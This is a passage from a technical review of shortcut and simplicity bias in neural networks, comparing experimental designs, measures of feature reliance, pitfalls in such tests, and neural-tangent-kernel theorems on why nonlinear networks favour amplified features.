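Hermann and colleagues state that reliance and shortcut bias both lie between −1 and +1. This is true of reliance when decisions are coded 0 and 1, but bias is the difference between two reliance scores and can fall outside that range. In this example, a network that used only the shortcut would have a bias of 1.69. When the features are equally predictive, the optimal classifier's reliance is 0, so the maximum bias is 1. A bias of 0.5 is therefore half the maximum when the features are equally predictive, but less than a third of the maximum in this example.

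The optimal reliance also depends heavily on the correlation, even if both predictivities stay at 0.9 and 0.85.

| Correlation σ | Core weight ÷ shortcut weight | Optimal accuracy | Optimal reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 95.0% | −0.34 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 92.0% | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 90.7% | −0.69 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 90.0% | −1.00 |

The optimal weight can be negative for weaker shortcuts. At a correlation of 0.6, this happens when the shortcut's predictivity is below about 0.78. The shortcut then carries more information about the random variation it shares with the core feature than about the label, so the optimal classifier subtracts it to cancel that variation. The reliance score takes absolute values, so it is the same whether a classifier counts the shortcut for a label or, with equal weight, against it.

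### Other designs

A simpler design makes all the features perfectly predictive in training and separates them only at test time. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, adapted a card-sorting test from neuroscience in this way. In a training set with three colours and three shapes, every object of the first colour has the first shape, and so on, so the label follows from either. The test set contains all nine combinations. For each cue *k*, the experimenters compute an unbiased accuracy, the share of test images on which the network's answer matches that cue:

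acc_k = (1/L^K) Σ P(answer = value of cue *k*)

L is the number of values per cue, K is the number of cues, and the sum runs over all L^K combinations. With three colours and three shapes, a network that follows colour alone scores 100% for colour and 33% for shape, because the two cues agree on three of the nine combinations.

Since every cue fits the training data perfectly, differences in predictivity cannot explain a network's preference for one cue. The design also handles several cues at once and works on any images with the right labels, including photographs of faces that differ in age, gender and ethnicity. But it cannot show how much less predictive an easier cue can be and still be preferred. It also has no optimal baseline, because the training data support every answer equally when the cues conflict. Finally, the method covers only labelled cues. On the faces, Scimeca and colleagues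 found that none of the three cues accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those in training, and they suspected an unlabelled shortcut.

Hermann and Lampinen varied how well a feature predicts the label. In their images of coloured, textured shapes, one feature always determined the label, and a second matched the label with a probability between 0.1, which is chance level for ten values, and 1. An optimal classifier can ignore the second feature at every probability. However, this design can't make colour slightly more or less available, because colour and shape differ in kind rather than degree.

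Hermann and Lampinen's bit strings come closer to the Gaussian design. The first 16 of 32 bits carry an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carry a parity-type feature that needs several layers. The hard feature has a predictivity of 0.9, while the easy feature's predictivity varies from 0.5 to 1. To measure reliance on one feature, they tested the network on strings in which the other carried no information about the label. They did not compare the network with an optimal classifier, but that comparison matters less here than with Gaussian features. If the two features err independently, the optimal classifier follows the more predictive one, as with the blurry photographs, so a network that switches to the easy feature before that feature's predictivity reaches 0.9 is biased toward it.

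In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built inputs from blocks whose classes take different numbers of straight pieces to separate. In a linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1. In a *k*-slab block, the two classes alternate across *k* regions. A typical input has one linear block and 49 slab blocks, and a random rotation mixes them all together. To make the linear block less predictive, they put a fraction *p* of its values between −0.1 and 0.1, where the values don't indicate the class. The best accuracy from that block alone is then 1 − *p*/2, or 95% when *p* is 0.1.

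To measure reliance, Shah and colleagues replaced one set of blocks with values from randomly chosen examples. If accuracy falls to 50% when they randomize the linear block and does not change when they randomize the slabs, the network uses only the linear block. Their design detects such all-or-nothing reliance well, and it needs no separate optimal baseline because the slabs always allow perfect accuracy. But it cannot show how a network should combine two imperfect features, because only the linear block is ever imperfect.

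In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) used strings of bits as inputs and defined a core feature and a simpler shortcut on separate sets of bits. Each feature is either a parity or a "staircase" function, whose terms build on one another so that a network can learn it in stages. The core feature always gives the label, and the shortcut agrees with it with probability λ, so λ is the shortcut's predictivity. They then correlated the network's decisions with each feature on strings where the two features are unrelated. A network that uses only the core feature scores 1 for the core and 0 for the shortcut.

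At λ = 0.5 the shortcut is useless for predicting the label, so Qiu and colleagues could measure how long the core feature takes to learn by itself. They also trained mainly on a continuous supply of fresh strings, so a shortage of data could not explain slow learning. Like the slab blocks, their design is limited because the core feature always predicts the label correctly.

Paren's noisy parities remove that limit because any feature can be imperfect. They also allow more than two features. In one experiment, a feature with 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85 competes with a second feature that has 6 to 12 bits and a predictivity between 0.5 and 1. In another, five easy features with predictivities of 0.6 compete with one harder feature that is always right. These experiments report accuracy rather than reliance, so a low score could mean that the network followed the weaker features, memorised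 the training strings or learned nothing.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* instead creates a shortcut by putting more training examples in some clusters than in others. Most examples fall into clusters where the shortcut gives the right label, and a few fall into clusters where it does not. Enlarging the majority clusters makes the shortcut both more predictive and more prominent in the data, so this design cannot separate predictivity from availability. In the paper's small two-dimensional example, cluster sizes affected the network's decision boundary when the clusters were spread out, but not when they were very tight. A test with unrealistically tight clusters could therefore miss an effect that occurs in ordinary data.

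| Design | Predictivities | What makes a feature easy or hard | Measure of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian features (Hermann and colleagues) | Core 0.9; shortcut 0.5 to 0.9 | Amplification, nesting | Decisions on a grid, minus the optimal classifier's |
| Matched cues (Scimeca and colleagues) | All 1 | Kind of cue | Accuracy for each cue on all combinations |
| Bit strings (Hermann and Lampinen) | Hard 0.9; easy 0.5 to 1 | Linear or parity-type | Accuracy when the other feature is uninformative |
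| Slab blocks (Shah and colleagues) | Complex 1; simple 0.95 or 1 | Number of straight pieces | Accuracy after randomising one set of blocks |
| Boolean functions (Qiu and colleagues) | Core 1; shortcut 0.5 to 1 | Degree and type of function | Correlation with each feature on balanced strings |
| Two noisy parities (Paren) | One 0.85; the other 0.5 to 1 | Number of bits | Test accuracy only |

### How such a test can mislead

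Without an optimal baseline, a researcher can mistake a justified use of the shortcut for a bias. A network with a reliance of −0.40 has a shortcut bias of 0.29 if the correlation between the features is 0.6. If the correlation is 0, the same network relies on the shortcut slightly less than the optimal classifier does. A preference that shifts when the experimenter changes only the correlation is a warning sign of this mistake. The baseline must also be fitted to data in which the features are linear. Hermann and colleagues fitted theirs to the embedded inputs in most experiments, but they used the hidden numbers in the nesting experiment because a linear method could not have recovered the core feature from the embedded inputs.

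Some probes fall far outside the training data. Taken separately, the grid's ranges cover about 98% of the shortcut's training values and 99% of the core feature's. But at the corners where the features conflict most, the combination is more than seven standard deviations from the centre of either class, so the training data contains nothing similar. The network's decisions there show how it extrapolates, which may differ from how it weighs the features on ordinary inputs. A researcher can check this by drawing new conflicting examples from the training distribution and testing whether the network relies on the same feature. Designs with perfectly matched cues don't allow this check, because their training distribution contains no conflicts.

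A test needs more than one random seed. Hermann and colleagues averaged ten runs in their main experiments, each with its own starting weights, and subtracted the optimal reliance within each run before averaging. Their nesting experiment had only three runs. Scimeca and colleagues also used ten sets of starting weights, Hermann and Lampinen used five for each condition on the bit strings, and Paren used at least five. An average can still hide disagreement between runs. A mean bias of 0.5 could come from ten networks near 0.5 or from five near 0 and five near 1, and reporting each run shows which.

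The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can also change the result. *Complexity Matters* used SGD. When *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) ran the staircase version of that design with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, the network used the core feature more than it did with SGD. A bias measured with one optimiser may therefore not carry over to a model trained with the other.

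The most serious error is to infer a preference from the behaviour of a network that cannot learn the core feature at all. The reliance score is not enough to detect this failure, because a network that gives the same answer to every input has a reliance of 0. In the worked example, the subtraction would turn that 0 into a shortcut bias of 0.69, larger than the bias of the network that used both features. A researcher should therefore check the network's accuracy before interpreting its bias.

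The researcher should also train the same network on the core feature alone. Shah and colleagues did this by removing the linear block, and their networks then reached 100% accuracy on the slabs, so the slabs were learnable. If the network fails this control, its training accuracy helps to explain why. Paren trained transformers on a single 18-bit parity for 10,000 steps. With 2,400 examples, a transformer was right on 99.3% of the training strings and 53.7% of new ones, so it had memorised the examples. With 80,000 examples, 10,000 steps were too few, and it was right on only 50.6% of the training strings. In either case, if the network relied on a shortcut, that would not show that it preferred the shortcut to a core feature it could have used.

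In the Gaussian design, this control requires setting the shortcut's amplification to zero. Lowering its predictivity to 0.5 is not enough. With a correlation of 0.6, the shortcut still indicates which way random variation has pushed the core feature, so using the shortcut can raise a classifier's accuracy from 90% to about 94.5%.

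## What the tests show when the two conflict

In most of these tests, networks rely on the easier feature more than the data justify, and in some they ignore a harder feature that predicts the label better. The size of the effect depends on how often the easier feature is wrong, how much data the network has and which architecture it uses.

### A linear feature against a more reliable parity

Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer fully connected network on 256 of their 32-bit strings and tested it on 512 others. The hard, parity-type feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time throughout. When the easy, linear feature was correct only half the time, the network relied on the parity feature. As the linear feature became more predictive, the network relied on it more and on the parity feature less. When the linear feature was correct 80% of the time, the network already relied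 on it more, although the parity feature was still more predictive.

This preference lowers accuracy even on ordinary data. A classifier that followed the parity would be right on 90% of new strings, compared with 80% for one that followed the linear feature. An inability to learn the parity can't explain the switch, because the same network learned it from 256 strings when the linear feature was useless. The exact switching point is less certain, because Hermann and Lampinen drew straight lines through the results.

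### Near-total reliance on the simplest feature

Shah and colleagues found a more extreme preference with inputs made of one linear block and 49 slab blocks, all perfectly predictive. They scored how well each network ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Randomising the linear block lowered the score to 0.50, while randomising all 49 slab blocks left it at 1.00. The result was the same with 249 slab blocks and a network of 2,000 hidden units, which had ample capacity to use them all. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks (which read an input one element at a time) all behaved this way.

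Networks also relied on the easier feature when it was nonlinear. When Shah and colleagues combined one 5-slab block with 49 blocks of 7 slabs, the networks used only the 5-slab block. Their confidence was the same whether or not the 7-slab blocks supported the answer, so confidence scores did not show that most of the evidence had changed.

Shah and colleagues tested larger networks on images joined in pairs. In one class, a handwritten 0 sat above a photograph of a car, and in the other, a handwritten 1 sat above a photograph of a truck. They called this data set MNIST-CIFAR, after the two collections that supplied the images. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy after training on 50,000 of these pairs. Swapping the photographs did not change their answers, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs alone were nearly enough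 to tell the classes apart, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy with only the photographs.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The data had one linear input, one 3-slab input and many pure-noise inputs. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the weights on the linear input were larger than those on the slab input by a factor that grew roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

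In all these cases the easy feature was as predictive as the hard ones, so relying on it did not lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues then made the linear block only 95% predictive and left the 7-slab blocks at 100%. They trained six fully connected networks, with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units, and tuned the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. The networks still used only the linear block.

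| | Accuracy across the six networks |
|---|---|
| Training data | 98.4% to 99.9% |
| New data | 94.0% to 94.9% |
| New data, slab blocks randomised | 94.1% to 94.6% |
| New data, linear block randomised | 49.7% to 49.8% |

The training accuracy is higher than the 95% that the linear block allows. The networks could have exceeded that limit by learning the slabs, but randomising the slabs made no difference on new data, so the networks had probably memorised most of the ambiguous training examples. Two common remedies also failed on these data sets. Ensembles of independently trained networks still depended on the simplest feature, as did networks given adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause errors.

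*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes part of this. It treats a network's top ranks, the strongest components in its spectrum, as its most important features. By that criterion, networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR do generally respond to the photographs. The two findings may be compatible, because a component can respond to the photograph without changing the network's final answer. Predicting which label the network will give depends on that answer, which Shah and colleagues measured directly.

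### Amplification, depth and nesting

Hermann and colleagues measured the shortcut bias of their default eight-layer network as they varied the amplification and the shortcut's predictivity. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, the bias remained even when the shortcut was less predictive than the core feature. The pattern was similar when they changed the correlation between the features from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8.

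They summarise this result as "Availability can override predictivity" and, as an example, plot the decisions of a network with a shortcut bias of 0.53. How often a network with that bias follows the shortcut depends on its position on the map. If the two features are equally predictive, it follows the shortcut on about three quarters of the grid points where the features conflict. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the correlation is 0.6, it does so on only about 42% of them.

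In that second case, the network still follows the core feature in most conflicts. The parity and slab experiments are stronger evidence that availability can reverse a network's choice, because in them the less predictive feature dominated the decisions.

Hermann and colleagues gave the shortcut a predictivity of 0.85, made it 64 times as strong as the core feature, and trained networks of different widths and depths on the same data. Deeper networks had a larger bias toward the shortcut, but the researchers report no comparable trend for width. Since the data did not change, availability is partly a property of the network, and a forecast based on a shallower network could underestimate how much a deeper one will rely on the shortcut.

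Nesting had a similar effect. With both features at equal strength, the networks preferred the one behind a single squashing step to the one behind further random layers, even when the shallow feature was less predictive. This evidence is weaker than the amplification result because Hermann and colleagues describe no control in which a network had to learn the deeply nested feature by itself, so part of the measured bias could come from networks that could not learn that feature at all. This is less of a worry for amplification, where both features are simple directions in the input.

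### Whether the 2020 experiments controlled difficulty

The reviewers of Hermann and Lampinen's paper were mainly concerned that the results might not transfer to real data such as ImageNet, and that the experiments did not control how difficult the features were. The second concern is fair for the images of coloured, textured shapes, because colour may differ from texture in ways that affect learning but that no probe detects.

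The objection applies less to the bit-string experiment, where the experimenters chose how hard each feature was. But because the experiment used only two levels of difficulty, it cannot show whether a network's reliance on a feature changes gradually as the feature gets harder or only when the feature stops being linear.

Other experiments make it unlikely that the 2020 result arose only because its two features were badly matched. The 5-slab and 7-slab blocks are the same kind of feature with different numbers of bands, yet the networks used only the simpler one. The nesting experiments add difficulty one layer at a time, and the amplification experiments change a feature's strength without changing the computation it requires. All of these experiments use artificial inputs, so the reviewers' question about real data remains open.

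### Is the preference only a matter of learning order?

One could still doubt that these results matter for a well-trained network. Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, so a preference for the easy feature may be a stage that ends with more data or longer training.

There is good evidence that networks learn simple statistics before more complicated ones. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for the study of training dynamics, cites Refinetti and colleagues (2023), who found that networks first learn the differences between class averages, then how input values vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. Early in training, language models' predictions similarly track how common each word is, and later they track pairs and then triples of words. The Waterbirds networks of Sagawa and colleagues also fit this order, because they did much better on the worst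 combination of bird and background after full training than after one pass through the data.

*Position* also suggests that networks may be biased toward patterns that occur unusually often, and that simple patterns may happen to be common in natural data. Frequency cannot explain the slab results, since every example contained every block.

To show that the preference fades, however, one has to show that the network eventually switches to the better feature. The compression account of Marty and colleagues gives a formula for when it should. Let L be the description length of a rule and *u* the uncertainty it leaves on each label, both in bits. A hard rule has a larger L and a smaller *u* than an easy one, and its total cost in bits is lower when the number of training examples, *N*, is large enough:

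*N* > (L_hard − L_easy) / (*u*_easy − *u*_hard)

Suppose a digit's shape always gives the right label, its colour is right only some of the time, and the shape rule takes 800 more bits to describe than the colour rule. The 800-bit figure is invented, and the other figures are calculated from the formula.

| How often colour is right | Uncertainty left by colour, in bits per label | Examples needed before shape is cheaper |
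|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | about 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.47 | about 1,700 |
| 98% | 0.14 | about 5,700 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

The better the shortcut, the more data it takes to displace it, and no amount of data displaces a perfect one.

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on the task of deciding whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. To estimate L for a feature, they trained networks on larger and larger samples in which only that feature was informative, then added up how much worse each network did on new examples than the final network. This is close to the online code, with a whole network in place of the probe. Because each feature has its own training data, the estimate does not depend on which feature a network would use when both are present.

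In one experiment, the colour of the digit agreed with the label 75% of the time and its shape always did. Small networks followed colour when trained on little data and shape when trained on more. In a second experiment, Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right 85% of the time. Each image also had a 32-pixel pattern along one edge that identified which of two environments it came from. A network that knew the environment could work out the label exactly from the colour, but it had to memorise 100 patterns to do so. The networks used shape at moderate sample sizes and switched to the edge patterns with more data, although the patterns would be useless in a new environment.

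Across many variations of these tasks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Adding noise to the shortcut made the networks switch earlier. According to the formula and the paper's main text, adding more edge patterns to memorise should delay the switch, although one of the paper's captions mistakenly states the opposite. The networks also switched gradually, whereas the formula predicts an abrupt switch because it compares rules that each use a single feature. All the networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because estimating L means training many networks from scratch. It is unknown whether the formula works as well for large networks.

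### When more data or training helps

The formula supports the sceptic when the shortcut makes mistakes that the core feature would correct. In those cases, enough extra data should move the network to the core feature. The formula also explains why the preference for digits in MNIST-CIFAR should be permanent. Classifying by the digits produced no errors there, so even a million more examples would not push the network to use the photographs.

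The case of the 95% linear block is harder to judge. The networks learned the slabs when Shah and colleagues removed the linear block, but the formula implies that this control is too lenient. Without the linear block, a network that ignores the slabs can only guess, so using them saves one bit per example. With it, the slabs help only on the 10% of examples where the linear block is uninformative, which saves 0.1 bits per example on average. If the linear rule takes few bits to describe, the networks would need about ten times as much data to switch to the slabs as they would to learn the slabs alone.

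The same reasoning applies to the bit strings of Hermann and Lampinen. A parity that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time saves about 0.53 bits per label compared with guessing, but only 0.25 compared with a linear feature that is right 80% of the time. The network would therefore need roughly twice as many strings to prefer the parity over the linear feature as to learn the parity when it is the only predictive feature. Neither group tested larger samples, so these experiments don't show whether the preference would have disappeared.

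Longer training on the same examples is less promising. In the slab experiment, the networks already classified up to 99.9% of the training examples correctly, so little error remained to drive them to learn the slabs. A network that memorises the shortcut's exceptions can stop improving before it learns the core feature, and training longer on the same examples does not make memorising harder, as adding examples does.

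Hermann and colleagues did not vary the number of examples or the length of training, so their map of shortcut bias does not settle whether slow learning explains the bias. A very faint core feature would be slow to learn, which supports the sceptic's view. But networks without nonlinear steps should also be slow to learn it, and they showed much less bias, so slow learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

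### Failing to learn a feature and preferring another

Some of Paren's parity experiments include runs in which the network has only one feature to learn. These runs show that more data can make a transformer fail even when there is no shortcut. The table below gives each transformer's accuracy on new strings after 10,000 steps of training on a noiseless parity.

| Training strings | Average passes per string | 10 bits | 12 bits | 16 bits |
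|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,067 | 100% | 100% | 90.2% |
| 8,000 | 320 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 24,000 | 107 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| 80,000 | 32 | 100% | 97.5% | 73.6% |
| Always new | none repeated | 78.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

The transformer that never saw the same string twice did no better than chance on 12 bits, even on its own training strings. It had failed to learn, which someone using only a reliance test could mistake for a preference.

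Paren attributes the failure to slower optimisation on more varied data. More steps help, but they do not remove the effect. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, a transformer learned 20-bit parities from 240,000 strings. On 22-bit parities, however, a transformer trained on 240,000 strings fitted its training data less well than one trained on 24,000 strings for a tenth as many steps. A curriculum can also speed up learning. Transformers learned best when they spent 90% of their training on a tenth of the 80,000 strings and the remaining 10% on the full set.

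Paren tested an 8-bit feature against one of 6 to 12 bits, using data in which the less predictive feature was wrong whenever the more predictive one was. A classifier therefore gains nothing by combining the two and should use only the more predictive one. With at least 80,000 training strings, both transformers and fully connected networks learned the more predictive feature in every setting, even when it was the longer one. The preference for the shorter feature faded with more data, as the sceptic would expect. The transformers needed more training steps as the data grew, though, and when training was fixed at 10,000 steps, they learned neither feature once the dataset was large enough.

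Paren's test of five weak features against a strong one that is always right had a less encouraging result. A majority vote of the weak features would be right about 68% of the time, so using the strong one could greatly improve accuracy. With 8,000 training strings, both architectures fitted about 99.9% of the training data. When the weak features had 4 or 6 bits each, the networks had difficulty using the strong feature once it reached 10 bits, but with 2-bit weak features they could use it up to 12 bits.

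The easiest weak features interfered least with learning the strong feature, the opposite of what would happen if networks neglected it because easier features were available. The number of bits is a better explanation. Five weak features of 2 bits add 10 bits to the input, while five of 6 bits add 30, and the network has to find the strong feature's hidden subset among all the input bits. A transformer could learn a 16-bit parity from 8,000 strings, but that control had no extra bits in the input. A fairer control would keep the weak features in the input but make them uninformative.

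Paren repeated the test with an unlimited supply of new strings and 100,000 steps. The fully connected networks improved in every setting, but the transformers often did worse than they had with 8,000 strings.

The architectures also differed on a data set with five features that ranged from 4 bits and 60% predictivity to 12 bits and 100%. No network came close to perfect accuracy on new strings. With 8,000 training strings, a small transformer did best, at about 78%, while most small fully connected networks overfitted. With more data, the fully connected networks did better. Paren describes the transformers as having a stronger simplicity bias, which protects them from memorising noise but makes long parities hard for them to learn. The training set-up may explain some of the difference, because at the same width setting the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used a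 different learning rate and more regularisation.

### Transformers and noisy inputs

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, studied a related problem in which the noise affects the inputs. They trained networks on noisy bit strings and tested whether the networks had learned the rule well enough to classify clean strings. Transformers succeeded on selected parity and majority rules that depend on only a few bits. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, failed on these rules even with modest noise. However, transformers typically failed on random juntas, which also depend on only a few bits but label each combination of them arbitrarily.

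Peters and colleagues explain this by a rule's sensitivity, meaning how readily its output changes when one input bit changes. Transformers are biased toward rules with low sensitivity, and noise tends to make a less sensitive rule the best one for the training data. For example, suppose the label is 1 only when three particular bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit a quarter of the time. When the three noisy bits are all 1, the chance that the original bits were all 1 is 0.75³, or 42%. The best guess is therefore 0 for every string, so a network that learns the optimal rule for the noisy data will be wrong on some clean strings. If the label is instead the parity of the three bits, the parity of the noisy bits still matches it 56% of the time, so parity remains the best guess.

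When the optimal rule for the noisy data is simpler than the true rule, it also predicts the training data better, so a network that learns it shows no shortcut bias in the sense of Hermann and colleagues. The evidence for a separate bias comes from another experiment, in which Peters and colleagues used the transformers' preference for simple rules to trap them in an incorrect solution. The transformers could escape when training included an extra penalty on highly sensitive solutions.

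## Why nonlinear networks show the bias, and when linear ones do too

A classifier can cancel a feature's amplification by giving the feature a smaller weight. Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks mostly do this, while nonlinear networks rely on the amplified feature more than the statistics justify. But under common training choices, linear networks show this bias too.

### Linear, ReLU and tanh layers compared

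A hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then usually applies an activation function such as ReLU or tanh. A linear network has no activation functions. Its output is a single weighted sum of the inputs no matter how many layers it has, so its decision boundary is flat.

Hermann and colleagues trained networks of depth 2 and width 128 on their two Gaussian features, which both had a predictivity of 0.9, with the shortcut 32 times as strong as the core feature. They changed only the activation function and kept the data and starting weights the same. The ReLU and tanh networks had a larger shortcut bias than the linear one. In a second experiment, they varied the shortcut's amplification and predictivity in networks with one hidden layer. Linear networks were "relatively unbiased" across the range, but a single layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias.

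The optimal boundary between the two Gaussian classes is a straight line, so the linear networks were not at a disadvantage, and the nonlinear networks had more flexibility than the task required.

Part of the difference may come from the corners of the test grid, which lie far outside the training data. The weights a linear network uses for ordinary examples also determine its decisions there, while a nonlinear network can fit the ordinary examples well and still behave differently at the corners.

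### Why a fully fitted linear model ignores scale

Suppose a linear model computes *w*_s *x*_s + *w*_c *x*_c, where *x*_s = α_s *z*_s is the amplified shortcut and *x*_c = α_c *z*_c is the amplified core feature. If α_s becomes ten times as large, dividing *w*_s by ten leaves every prediction the same. So for every linear classifier on the original data, there is one on the amplified data with the same predictions and the same loss. If only one set of predictions reaches the lowest loss, a model trained until it reaches that loss will make those predictions, whatever the amplification.

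Hermann and colleagues' data meet this condition. The two classes overlap, so the squared-error loss they used has one best linear solution. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and a correlation of 0.6, that solution multiplies *z*_s by 0.15 and *z*_c by 0.37, the same proportions as in the optimal classifier described earlier. If the shortcut is 64 times as strong, the weight on *x*_s falls to 0.0024 and the predictions stay the same.

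A ReLU network could also cancel the amplification by shrinking its first-layer weights. But many functions may fit 3,200 training examples about equally well, and the scale of the inputs can affect which one gradient descent reaches. This may explain why the two kinds of network differ, though Hermann and colleagues base their own explanation on the neural tangent kernel.

### The kernel theorems

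When gradient descent changes a network's weights to fit one example, its outputs on other examples change too. The neural tangent kernel measures this effect. For inputs *x* and *x*′, it multiplies the output's derivative with respect to each weight at *x* by the same derivative at *x*′, and sums the products. A large value means that training on *x*′ strongly affects the output at *x*.

In a very wide network with suitably scaled starting weights, each weight barely moves during training, so the kernel stays almost constant. Training then amounts to kernel regression, which predicts a new input's label from the training labels, using the kernel to measure how similar inputs are.

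A kernel has eigenfunctions, which are patterns over the inputs that the kernel only rescales, each by its eigenvalue λ. Under squared-error loss, the part of the network's error that matches a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first and never learns those with an eigenvalue of zero.

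Hermann and colleagues analysed two-layer networks on their Gaussian data. For each feature, let *u* be its amplification α times its class mean μ, so *u*_s = α_s μ_s and *u*_c = α_c μ_c. In the plane of the two features, the class centres are **u** = (*u*_s, *u*_c) and −**u**. They let the spread within each class shrink towards zero to make the integrals solvable, and proved four theorems.

1. The linear kernel, *k*(*x*, *x*′) = *x*·*x*′, has one non-zero eigenvalue, |**u**|². Its eigenfunction is φ(*x*) = **u**·*x* / |**u**|².
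2. The ReLU kernel is |*x*||*x*′| *h*(*c*), where *c* is the cosine of the angle between the inputs and *h*(*c*) = [*c*(π − arccos *c*) + √(1 − *c*²)]/π. Hermann and colleagues replaced *h* with the quadratic 0.265(1 + *c*)². The resulting kernel has two non-zero eigenvalues, both 0.53|**u**|². One eigenfunction is the linear one above. The other is |*x*|(1 + *c*²)/(2|**u**|), with *c* now the cosine of the angle between *x* and **u**, and it takes the same value at both class centres.
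3. In a linear network, the difference in sensitivity between the two features is always zero.
4. In a ReLU network, the difference is zero for the first eight derivatives. At the ninth it equals 5670 (*u*_s *u*_c)⁸ (*u*_s² − *u*_c²) / |**u**|¹⁸.

Theorems 3 and 4 depend on a special definition of sensitivity. Hermann and colleagues take the kernel's prediction *f*, multiply one feature of the class centre by a factor *b*, and call the resulting prediction *g*. The alignment γ is the normalised overlap between *f* and *g*, which is 1 when they have the same shape. A feature's sensitivity is the derivative of γ with respect to *b* at *b* = 1, taken at the lowest order where its size differs between the two features. If the more amplified feature has the larger sensitivity, they call the network biased towards the more available feature.

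The linear network has only one eigenfunction, so *g* is always a multiple of *f*. Normalising removes the constant factor, so γ stays at 1 and every derivative is zero.

### Deriving the sign rule

The paper reaches Theorem 4 by differentiating a long expression nine times, but a shorter route gives the same formula.

1. Scaling one feature turns the class centre through some angle θ. Apart from a common factor, the linear part of the ReLU prediction changes by cos θ and the other part by (1 + cos² θ)/2. For small angles these differ by only θ⁴/8, which makes γ approximately 1 − θ⁸/512.
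2. If the shortcut's factor is 1 + *t*, then tan θ = *t* *u*_s *u*_c / (|**u**|² + *t* *u*_s²).
3. For small *t*, θ⁸ is therefore about (*t* *u*_s *u*_c / |**u**|²)⁸ × (1 − 8*t* *u*_s² / |**u**|²). Scaling the core feature instead gives the same expression with *u*_c² in the last bracket.
4. The *t*⁸ terms are identical for the two features, and the *t*⁹ terms differ only through *u*_s² and *u*_c². Differentiating nine times multiplies the difference by 9! × 8/512, which is 5670.

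Everything in the formula is positive except possibly *u*_s² − *u*_c². If the shortcut is the more amplified feature, the network is biased towards it when α_s μ_s is greater than α_c μ_c, or

α_s / α_c > μ_c / μ_s

Suppose the amplified feature has a predictivity of 0.7 and the other has 0.9, so their means are 0.52 and 1.28. The bias favors the amplified feature once it is more than about 2.4 times as strong as the other. At twice the strength, the products of strength and mean are 1.05 and 1.28, so the bias favors the more predictive feature. At three times, they are 1.57 and 1.28, so it favors the amplified one.

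| Predictivity of the amplified feature | Its mean | Amplification at which the bias switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.13 | 10.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 5.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 2.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.0 |

The other feature has a predictivity of 0.9 in every row. When the two are equally predictive, any amplification favours the amplified one.

### How far to trust the rule

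The least realistic assumption is that the spread shrinks toward zero. A predictivity of 0.7 requires classes that overlap heavily, but if the spread goes to zero while the means stay fixed, every feature becomes perfectly predictive. The table converts predictivities into means using a spread of 1, while the theorem assumes a spread close to zero, so the thresholds are only a rough guide to ordinary data.

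Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by running kernel regression on 50 training examples. Both features had a standard deviation of 0.01. One had a mean of 1 and the other a mean of 10 or 0.1. The pattern of signs matched the theory, both with the quadratic and with *h* itself. This is good evidence that the quadratic does not distort the direction of the bias. But each mean was at least ten standard deviations from zero, so both features were almost perfectly predictive. In the main experiments the standard deviation was 1 and no mean exceeded 1.28.

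The rule also gives only the direction of the bias, not its size. When two features have equal products and an experimenter doubles one of them, γ falls by about 0.0000002. With the exact *h*, the fall is about 0.000007, and the features first differ at the seventh derivative instead of the ninth. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) uses a different formula for the two-layer ReLU kernel, with 2*c* in place of *c* in front of the bracket. That formula covers training both layers, whereas *h* alone covers training only the output weights. With it, the fall is about 0.001. The direction of the bias is the same in all three cases, but its size varies several thousandfold.

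The rule compares the two features with each other and does not subtract the optimal classifier's reliance, so a positive sign is not the same as a positive shortcut bias. The rule also leaves out the effect of depth and the correlation between the features.

Theorem 3 is weaker evidence for the linear exemption than it appears. The linear kernel's prediction is proportional to **u**·*x*, which multiplies *z*_s by α_s² μ_s and *z*_c by α_c² μ_c. With a shortcut 64 times as strong and predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, it weights the shortcut about 3,300 times as heavily. On the test grid, this predictor would start to follow the amplified feature in most conflicts at the same point that the sign rule gives for ReLU networks. It counts as unbiased under Theorem 3 only because γ is unaffected by a change in overall size.

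Real linear networks avoid this result because examples vary within each class. This variation gives the kernel a second pattern to learn, which lets the model correct its weights. The theory assumes no variation within classes, so the second pattern is missing. The experiment and the scaling argument are therefore stronger support for the claim that linear networks are exempt from the bias, though the scaling argument applies only to a fully fitted model with one best solution.

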